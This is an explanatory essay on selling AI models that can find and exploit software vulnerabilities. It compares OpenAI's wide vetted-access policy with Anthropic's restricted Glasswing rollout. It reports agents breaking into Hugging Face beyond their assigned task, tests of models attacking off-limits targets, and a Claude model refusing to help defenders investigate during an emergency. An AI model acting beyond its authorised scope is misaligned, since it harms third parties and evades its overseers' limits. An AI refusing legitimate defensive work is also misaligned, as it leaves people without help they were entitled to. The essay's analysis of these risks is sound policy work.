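# Should AI systems that can hack be sold, and under what controls?

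## What is for sale: AI systems that find and exploit software flaws

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider crash a machine, read private data or take control. Much of computer security consists of finding these mistakes before attackers do. For decades this work depended on automated testing tools and a fairly small number of skilled people. In 2026 several AI companies introduced language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can do much of the searching on their own and write the code that uses a mistake to break in. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced its first such model in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which described these systems as better than "all but the most skilled humans" at both tasks.

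The companies have sold some versions to anyone with an account and others only under vetted access, meaning only to customers whose identity and purpose the seller has checked. In June 2026 the American government issued a licence order. People disagree about what the companies should do partly because their values differ and partly because they disagree about the facts, starting with what the systems can do.

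### From a mistake to a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Most flaws never become vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the history of a flaw that did, in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for nearly every major service that handles it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into regions called slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture. Every entry in the table starts at 65,535, which the programmers chose to mean "no slice owns this yet". The counter that numbers the slices has no upper limit. Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never comes near 65,535, but a file that packs 65,536 slices into one frame reaches it. The decoder then treats an empty position as a real neighbour and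 writes data outside the memory it is supposed to use.

The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Automated testing tools ran the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. The FFmpeg flaw was not developed into one. It lets an attacker misplace only a few bytes, and Carlini and colleagues thought this would make a working exploit hard to build. Much of the skill in attacking lies in building exploits, because modern systems have several layers of protection and an attacker often has to combine several vulnerabilities to get through them. One browser exploit that Anthropic's model wrote combined four vulnerabilities.

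Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed reports it to the software's maintainers, describing where it is, what input triggers it and how serious it looks. The maintainers reproduce the problem, change the code and publish the change, called a patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's deadline is 90 days plus a further 45. A patch doesn't protect anyone until the people who run the software install it, which can take a long time.

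A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. A known-flaw exploit uses a vulnerability, called an "N-day" in the trade, that is already public but not yet fixed on every machine. Known-flaw exploits are more dangerous than they sound, because a published patch shows attackers exactly which lines of code were wrong, and anyone who can read it and quickly write an exploit can attack everyone who is slow to update.

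### Why repair and attack need much the same skill

Security people call a tool or skill dual use when it serves both defence and attack. Anthropic's researchers search for flaws in a way that shows how close the two uses are. They put the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a work loop, and cut it off from the internet. They then give it a short prompt to find a security vulnerability in a program. The model first ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to hold an interesting flaw, and separate copies start on the most promising files. Each copy reads the code, guesses where an assumption might fail, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. It either stops without a finding or produces a bug report with an exploit that demonstrates the flaw. A final copy reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pursue.

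This procedure is the same for attack and defence until somebody decides where to send the report. Defenders cannot easily skip the demonstration, because maintainers receive many false alarms. A working demonstration confirms that a flaw is real, helps maintainers decide how urgent it is, and lets them check that the patch has closed it. Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which they say made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

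The overlap is large but not complete, and for a short time a company could sell a model that found flaws but was nearly useless for exploiting them. A month before the April announcement, Anthropic described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", with a success rate near zero at writing exploits unaided. That gap closed with the next model, and if it had lasted, much of the present argument would not have arisen.

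### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a group of large technology and security companies, along with more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mythos Preview was far better than the earlier Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws in the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, and had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. The flaws were already known, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had patched all of them in its next version. The exploits worked against that part of the browser running alone, and an attacker would need further steps to take control of somebody's computer.

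A wider test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters the programs. The researchers graded each crash on a five-level scale, from an ordinary crash (level 1) to complete control over what the program does next (level 5). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs, all fully patched.

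The oldest of its published finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known chiefly for its security and used in firewalls. The flaw was in the code that tracks which pieces of data the other computer has received. It combined two small errors, one typically harmless and the other normally unreachable, that together let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. The model found this flaw and the one in FFmpeg without human help after the first prompt. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and yielded several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

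Both of these flaws let an attacker crash software but not take control of it. But the model also wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, a related operating system, that gave an attacker on the network full control of a file server without an account there. Users also seem to need less skill than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits of this general type in the evening and found a complete, working one in the morning.

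Outsiders have to take the seller's word for much of this. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when Anthropic published, so it withheld the details of the rest. It posted cryptographic fingerprints of the documents, which will let outsiders confirm later that it held them in April. Contractors did review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they agreed exactly with its severity estimate in 89% of them. This suggests that the model was not presenting trivial bugs as serious ones, at least in that sample.

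The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, independently tested Mythos Preview on a different ability, carrying out a full network intrusion. This takes much more than one exploit, since the attacker has to get in, look around, and move from one machine to the next. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, the model completed the whole sequence in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker with many possible targets needs only one attempt to succeed, though on a live network each failure also gives defenders a chance to notice.

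### GPT-6 Cyber and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Cyber seven months later, on 5 November 2026. It is a cyber model, an AI model that is sold or lent for security work and answers requests ordinary versions refuse. Its best-known figures come from one very large exercise on the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline in which agents look for vulnerabilities, confirm them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them, and draft patches.

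Of the 1,724 Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber managed to reproduce, it turned 948, or 55%, into working exploits, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model from July, had managed 166 in the same harness. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The total cost was about $1.2 million, and Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts it at roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), quoting the news site Axios, adds that at least ten of the techniques were new and that human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them.

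All 948 exploits raise the privileges of someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, up to full control. This is serious on a server with many users, or after an intruder has got in another way, but the exploits alone do not let an outsider into a Linux server. The comparison with 166 is also between a specialised model and a general one from the previous generation. ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability, allows a fairer comparison between two cyber models. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored 32.1%. That is a gain of about half in three months, whereas the Linux figures differ by a factor of nearly six.

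There is some doubt about how much the specialised training adds. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra, the general model it is based on, on most security tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) summarises an assessment by the outside laboratory Irregular, which found the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

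OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to leave alone whatever the customer has not authorised it to attack. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives the model a difficult assignment with easy but off-limits targets around it. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber went after off-limits targets in 0.07% of runs without special safety instructions and in none with them, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Buyers therefore have to consider what such a system may do unasked, as well as how capable it is.

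OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest tier in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's own document, first published in December 2023, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and guides what OpenAI does when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold:

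- it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems and without human intervention; or
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general statement of the goal.

A model needs only one of these routes to be rated Critical. The tier below, High, already covers models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits, so Critical mostly adds the requirement that a model succeed against many well-defended systems without a person guiding the work. The first route requires success against many hardened systems, not all of them, which may explain how a model can be rated Critical and still fail against the hardest targets in OpenAI's tests.

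The rating does not determine who may buy a model. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, and OpenAI released it to the general public on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justifies the release by citing the safeguards around the model, including greater resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards were meant to block. A Critical rating therefore describes what a model could do without safeguards. The seller makes both that rating and the separate judgement of how much danger remains with safeguards in place.

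### Four things a company can sell

"Selling a model that can hack" covers at least four different transactions, and they leave the seller with very different amounts of control.

The most common kind is a general model with the dangerous uses blocked. Anybody can buy it. The seller relies on training the model to refuse harmful requests and usually also on safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Claude Fable 5.2 is an example. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price as $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word.

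A company can also sell a cyber model to vetted customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and costs the same, but it comes without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). It costs less than a third as much as Mythos Preview did in April, when the price was $25 and $125 once a customer had used up its share of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic set aside. Vetted customers pay no more than the general public, so only the checks restrict who can buy Mythos.

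OpenAI gives its cyber models extra training and also loosens their refusals, and the looser refusals make a large practical difference. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's own testing, far more than the general GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders has two tiers, and the specialised models are in the upper one, Daybreak Red. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) describes the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, as access to GPT-5.6 Sol with the system-level security blocks removed.

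With results-only access, the seller runs the model and gives the customer only a finished product, such as a patch. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a similar scheme with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's models search open-source software, engineers review the findings, and maintainers receive the reviewed findings and help with the patches. OpenAI presents the scheme as support for maintainers. The Linux exercise gives a rough idea of what such a result costs to produce, at a little over $1,000 per exploited flaw, excluding pay for human reviewers.

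Last, a company can hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. If the company publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can run it without the developer's oversight. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which anyone can download for free, but it has not published the weights of the models described above. A user who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot monitor how the model is used or take it back. In the other three arrangements, the model stays on computers run by the seller or its cloud partners, and the seller can still cut off a customer.

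### Releases in 2026

The abilities grew quickly before any of these products existed. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating seven months later. Between the two ratings, it released a cyber model about every two months; OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) give the dates of the summer releases. Anthropic's releases were less steady because government directives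 forced it to withdraw earlier versions of Fable and Mythos for a time.

| Date (2026) | Release | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first model rated High; Claude Opus 4.6 in the same week | General public | Nolan |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's first cyber model | Security professionals, by application | Riley |
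| 22 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | Defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | OpenAI |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, all rated High | General public | OpenAI |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber, with the two Daybreak tiers | Approved defenders | OpenAI |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, the first model rated Critical | General public, with safeguards | OpenAI |
| Late September | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders first | Riley |
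| 6 October | Anthropic's enlarged Cyber Verification Program, including Claude Mythos 5.1 | Qualifying security professionals, in three tiers | Anthropic |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical | Selected Daybreak Red customers, then the whole tier | Riley |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | General public for Fable, authorised organisations for Mythos | Anthropic |

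## The case for selling to every verified defender

Anthropic restricted its launch of Claude Mythos Preview, but a week later OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would open its vetted programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams. Those willing to undergo the most verification could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

OpenAI bases this policy on three principles. Under "democratized access", it wants to make the tools as widely available as it can while preventing misuse, and to use clear, objective criteria to decide who gets them. Under "iterative deployment", it releases systems carefully, learns from how people use them, and revises the models and safeguards. Under "ecosystem resilience", it supports other defenders with grants, help for open-source projects, and tools that find and patch flaws.

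The policy also rests on OpenAI's argument that, because cyber skills are dual use, risk "isn't defined by the model alone". It also depends on who the user is, what reasons there are to trust them, and how much access they have. On this view, whether a model is too dangerous to sell depends partly on the buyer, so a company might reasonably sell a model to a hospital's security contractor and refuse to sell it to a stranger.

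### The premises

The fullest statement of the case is OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from the same month. It rejects both unrestricted release and a policy of confining the models to a few chosen organisations. Put together with the company's other statements, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers will get tools like these whether or not the leading companies sell them.
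2. Defenders are numerous, and most of them are small.
3. A company that picks a few favoured customers is deciding arbitrarily who gets protection.
4. A seller can identify legitimate defenders by objective checks and can automate much of the checking.
5. Use by many customers teaches the seller where its safeguards fail.
6. Therefore, companies should sell to every defender who passes the checks, with stricter checks for stronger models.

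The argument also depends on wide sale helping defenders more than attackers, because some attackers will pass the checks and others will steal the accounts of honest customers. OpenAI writes that it is confident AI can shift the balance toward defence, but the plan contains no estimate of how much wide sale would help either group.

### Attackers will not wait

OpenAI expects advanced cyber abilities to spread worldwide as techniques circulate, competitors adapt and open-source models improve. It also says criminals can already do real harm with mid-tier systems, because so many organisations run old software and patch it late. If so, restricting the best models denies defenders better tools while attackers still have useful ones.

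Advanced hacking capabilities spread quickly among the leading AI companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), a source familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber considered it roughly on par with Mythos Preview, which was then a month old. But OpenAI has far more money and expertise than a criminal group. This rapid spread supports wide sale only if attackers are not far behind, and how long a restriction delays them is a separate factual question.

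### Small defenders, and who chooses among them

The premise about small defenders has stronger evidence. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of widely used open-source projects, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Hospitals, school districts and water utilities are often short of security staff too. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) points out that many organisations have no round-the-clock team to respond when news of a flaw breaks on a Friday night.

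It is less clear that these defenders need to buy the model themselves. OpenAI concedes in its plan that many smaller hospitals and utilities lack the capacity to run such systems, and proposes to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. In the partner programme that OpenAI launched in June, security firms use the model in the products they sell, so their customers benefit without direct access. A water utility protected this way doesn't need to be on the list of buyers as long as its vendor is. The premise is therefore a stronger argument for spreading the benefits widely than for having a long list of buyers. The premise applies most directly to independent researchers and open-source maintainers, who can use the models themselves but would rarely appear on a list of large partners. Price matters to them as well, and in September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*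 committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services.

OpenAI also thinks it is not "practical or appropriate" for anyone to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

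This complaint is partly about fairness and partly about what a seller can know, since it can't predict which small project will turn out to have a flaw that affects everyone. OpenAI also picks customers. The first participants it named in April included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and its plan gives priority to the financial sector and to companies that protect many others. But defenders outside these groups can apply and be judged against general criteria, instead of having to wait for an invitation as they would under an invitation-only program.

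### Checking the buyer and learning from use

If risk depends on the user, the seller needs a way to tell users apart. OpenAI wants to do this based on evidence rather than case-by-case decisions by its staff. Individuals start with an automated identity check, which, according to the software developer Willison (2026), uses a photo of a government ID. Access to stronger models requires more proof.

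OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of a published vulnerability and offered safer help, such as a tool to detect affected versions. GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration for a verified defender but declined when the user then asked to try it on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out that second request. The safeguards for verified defenders using GPT-5.5 were still meant to block stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

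An identity check establishes who somebody is, but the danger depends more on what they intend to attack and whether they have permission. OpenAI says that wider access requires more confidence about which systems a customer is targeting and whether the work is authorised, and it expects access to broaden as verification improves. It also warns that it may know less about users and their purposes when they reach the model through another company's platform. So the premise that sellers can identify defenders objectively is partly a forecast about checks that OpenAI is still developing.

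One good example supports the case for learning from use. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate work. OpenAI then built a test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits, and found that the model completed only 57.3% of them. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed nearly all of them. Laboratory testing alone might not have shown how much the refusals bothered professionals. However, OpenAI learned in this case that its safeguards blocked too much, which customers have good reason to report. An attacker who finds a safeguard that blocks too little will keep quiet about it, so the seller has to discover such failures through monitoring or from victims.

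OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Shao reports that the company sees security as an important route to more business customers and has hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Gartner, a market research firm, forecasts that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity will nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. OpenAI's interest is a reason to look for versions of the argument from people who aren't selling the product, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

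### An academic version, with tighter limits

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) made one version of this case in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. It starts from the economics of attacking. An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. The need for skilled labour has kept that cost high, so attackers have concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude automated attacks on everyone else.

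AI can make attacks on small organisations profitable even if most attempts fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small clinic would pay a ransom of $5,000. If an attempt requires $10,000 of expert labour, no profit-seeking attacker will bother. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $20, the attacker profits even when only one attempt in 200 succeeds, because the average return is $25 per attempt. Tailored attacks then become profitable against thousands of organisations that were never worth the expense before.

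Zhuo and colleagues argue that the usual safeguards will not prevent this. Removing exploits from a model's training data does little, because the danger comes from general skill at reasoning and writing code. Refusal training fails once attackers have the model's weights. Filters on requests and answers can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Access controls stop working when somebody publishes, leaks or reproduces the model. Defenders therefore need attacking agents of their own, to learn in advance how attacks will happen.

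They also consider that criminals may be slow to adopt such unreliable tools, and reply that early phishing kits and exploit frameworks were unreliable too but still profitable. Later events support this reply. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe JadePuffer, a ransomware operation from July 2026, as the first documented case that a language model carried out entirely. The models have also improved faster than the February paper might have led readers to expect. The best score it listed on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, was 28.9%, and in June OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

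But Zhuo and colleagues accept limits that OpenAI does not. They want developers to test each version of an attacking agent and assign it to a release tier based on its measured ability. The agent would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are replicas of real networks isolated from the public internet. Tamper-evident logs would record everything it does. Developers would then use its findings to train and release separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws.

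This argument supports building systems that can hack, but gives little support to selling them to every verified defender. Its plan for release is closer to results-only access. The argument also relies on developers being able to separate repair from attack, which has looked harder since Mythos Preview improved at both.

### The Metasploit precedent

Security professionals argued about attack tools long before language models existed. Happe and colleagues describe a debate in which supporters of full disclosure published flaws and tools openly to force defenders to act, while software makers and emergency response teams preferred coordinated disclosure.

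Metasploit is the best-known product of the side that favours releasing hacking tools openly. H. D. Moore released it in 2003 as a free collection of exploits that a user can aim at a chosen machine. Criminals could download it as easily as anyone else. Its supporters replied that criminals already had exploits, while ordinary administrators had no easy way to check that a patch worked or convince a manager that a flaw was serious. Metasploit became standard equipment for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report how they did it.

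Supporters of wide sale see this as an encouraging precedent, and OpenAI's policy is much more cautious than Moore's. OpenAI can check its customers and cut them off, whereas anyone could use Metasploit without proving who they were, and nobody could take back a copy.

Happe and colleagues think the comparison with Metasploit fails for another reason. Metasploit let more people use exploits, but it contained a fixed set that people had selected, and the operator chose the target. An AI agent also lets more people use exploits, but it behaves less predictably and the range of things it can do is open-ended. When only one of these limits loosens, the others can compensate, but an agent loosens all three. The norms of disclosure do not carry over easily either. Someone who writes an exploit for a particular flaw can wait for the patch before publishing, but a general agent isn't tied to one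 flaw, so there is no single patch to wait for.

The precedent is also weaker evidence than its supporters suggest. Metasploit's popularity among testers shows that defenders found it useful, but not how many attacks it made easier or whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

### Power without training

The most serious objection is that cheap AI tools bring in people without professional training. Security professionals usually learn the field's ethics along with its techniques over a long training. Happe and colleagues argue that pay-as-you-go AI lets people skip this, and they call the result a "capability-ethics gap". The newcomers lack the profession's norms and the skill to tell whether the code a model gives them does what they intended. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training got exploits from a model overnight, which shows how little training the work now takes. Happe and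 colleagues conclude that, in the short term, the technology favours attackers.

A supporter of verified sale can reply that this objection applies mainly to open release. Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models, but for models with offensive abilities they recommend closed weights and thorough know-your-customer checks, an approach close to OpenAI's policy. They also accept that AI agents could bring security testing to organisations that cannot afford it today.

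Refusing to help can also harm defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with a Claude Opus model. Its cybersecurity safeguards led it to refuse, so they had to switch to an open-weight model during the emergency. Vetted access would have helped only if they had already gone through the checks, which is a reason to verify many organisations early.

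The tier for most defenders is also much more restricted than "AI that can hack" suggests. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests with the general public's level of access and 2% with Daybreak Blue access. Blue customers get help with reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents, but the model refuses nearly all the most dangerous work. Only Daybreak Red customers get a model that does most of that work.

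Identity checks address the objection about criminals better than the one about careless users. A well-meaning beginner can pass every check and still damage a system by mistake because they don't understand what an agent is about to do. To close the gap that Happe and colleagues describe, sellers would have to check competence as well as identity, at least for the strongest models. That would exclude some of the small defenders the policy is meant to help.

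### What would change a supporter's mind

Wide sale would look much worse if attackers turned out to be years behind, or if investigators kept tracing attacks to verified accounts. It would also look worse if defenders found flaws faster than they could fix them. OpenAI itself said in June that defenders were overwhelmed by the number of vulnerabilities and that patching had become the bottleneck. It also reported that its security tool had automatically judged more than 500,000 findings fixed, and that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 as fixed. These totals do not show how many of the flaws were serious. A count from April gave just over 3,000 fixed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

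OpenAI's plan lists what it would do if the risk increased: block more requests, reduce how much customers can use, make them verify themselves again, move them to a lower tier, or remove them. These measures deal with bad customers, but OpenAI's conduct since August suggests that it will also narrow access because of the model itself. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra and was slowing it down. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) connects the company's caution with the break-in at Hugging Face. At the general release in September, only a limited group of testers could use Astra's full cyber abilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

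The staged release of GPT-6 Cyber in November followed the same pattern. Supporters of wide sale can accept a restricted start like this if it is short and the other verified defenders get access afterward.

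## The case for starting with a few and widening slowly

OpenAI treats a restricted start as a short precaution before wider sale, but Anthropic made it the main feature of its April launch. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had a similar tool.

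### Why maintainers go first

The argument starts from the fact that Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than people could check and patch them. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Attackers with the same model need only one flaw they can exploit. If both sides had received the model on the same day, attackers could have been using exploits while maintainers were still sorting reports. A head start, a period when only defenders have the capability, lets repairs begin first.

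Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release. The paper's test used 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice inside V8 on 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so on any of them in the same harness.

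A small first group can protect many people because so many organisations run the same software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who don't have access to the model. Later customers tend to protect fewer outsiders, but each one adds some risk of a leak. As an invented example, suppose each customer has an independent 1% chance of leaking the model within a year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 customers and about 87% with 200.

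### Who got access, and when

Twelve organisations launched the project: Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations to scan their own code and open-source software. It donated $4 million to open-source security groups, on top of the $100 million in usage credits. Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

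The slow pace was not entirely Anthropic's choice. In late April it wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to fear of misuse and concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

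The expansion came on 2 June and was larger than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, many in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before receiving the model.

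### Why delay, and not permanent secrecy

Anthropic never proposed to restrict this level of ability to a small group permanently. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to match Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By May, Anthropic had narrowed this to 6 to 12 months. Because the model's hacking skill came from general progress that every large AI company is pursuing, a rival could reach the same level without trying to build a hacking tool.

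The case for withholding such a model permanently depends on nobody else being able to build one. If rivals will have one within a year, withholding it protects people for a year at most, and defenders who never received it then face attackers who have one. Anthropic accepted this in June, when it wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. That is roughly a thousand times the membership of Glasswing after the expansion.

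Anthropic made general release depend on safeguards that could reliably stop misuse, and on 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no company had developed them. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 blocked a great deal, which helps reconcile the two decisions. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called the launch settings deliberately conservative and acknowledged they would turn away some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The hacking abilities stayed with a small group, while the public got the model's other abilities after two months.

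In August Anthropic began offering results-only access more widely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can prompt the model directly, so customers who receive only a patch or an alert need less scrutiny.

### Whether a head start can do its job

The plan works only if the head start is long enough for repairs, and coordinated disclosure alone can take up most of the six months. If maintainers learn of a flaw on launch day and take the full 90 days to patch it, and users then have 45 days to update before the details are published, the process takes four and a half months. If a partner finds a flaw in the third month, those deadlines could extend past the end of the six months.

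Defenders keep their head start until attackers can use a comparable model, which could happen if a company releases one with weak safeguards or publishes its weights. A rival developing such a model does not end the head start by itself. Within about a month, OpenAI had a model that one source considered comparable, but OpenAI also gave it only to vetted defenders. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought in April that open-weight models were about six months behind at finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He called Glasswing "really necessary" for that reason.

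Stamos also asked whether the flaws will run out, which matters more than the number of months. If the models have moved just beyond human ability and the flaws they can find are a "huge but finite pool", defenders who work through the pool will be much safer afterwards. But each new model might instead find kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. Sellers would then have to hold back every stronger model for a while to give defenders a new head start, and maintainers would never catch up. Anthropic expects to face decisions like this again as models improve.

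The first group also has to cover the risks that everyone shares, and it did this well for operating systems, browsers and cloud services. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which helped with software whose maintainers were not members. But a patch for Linux does not fix a payment system that a bank wrote for itself. European banking supervisors argued in the spring that banks without the model could not realistically test their own systems against an attacker who had it, as The Next Web reported.

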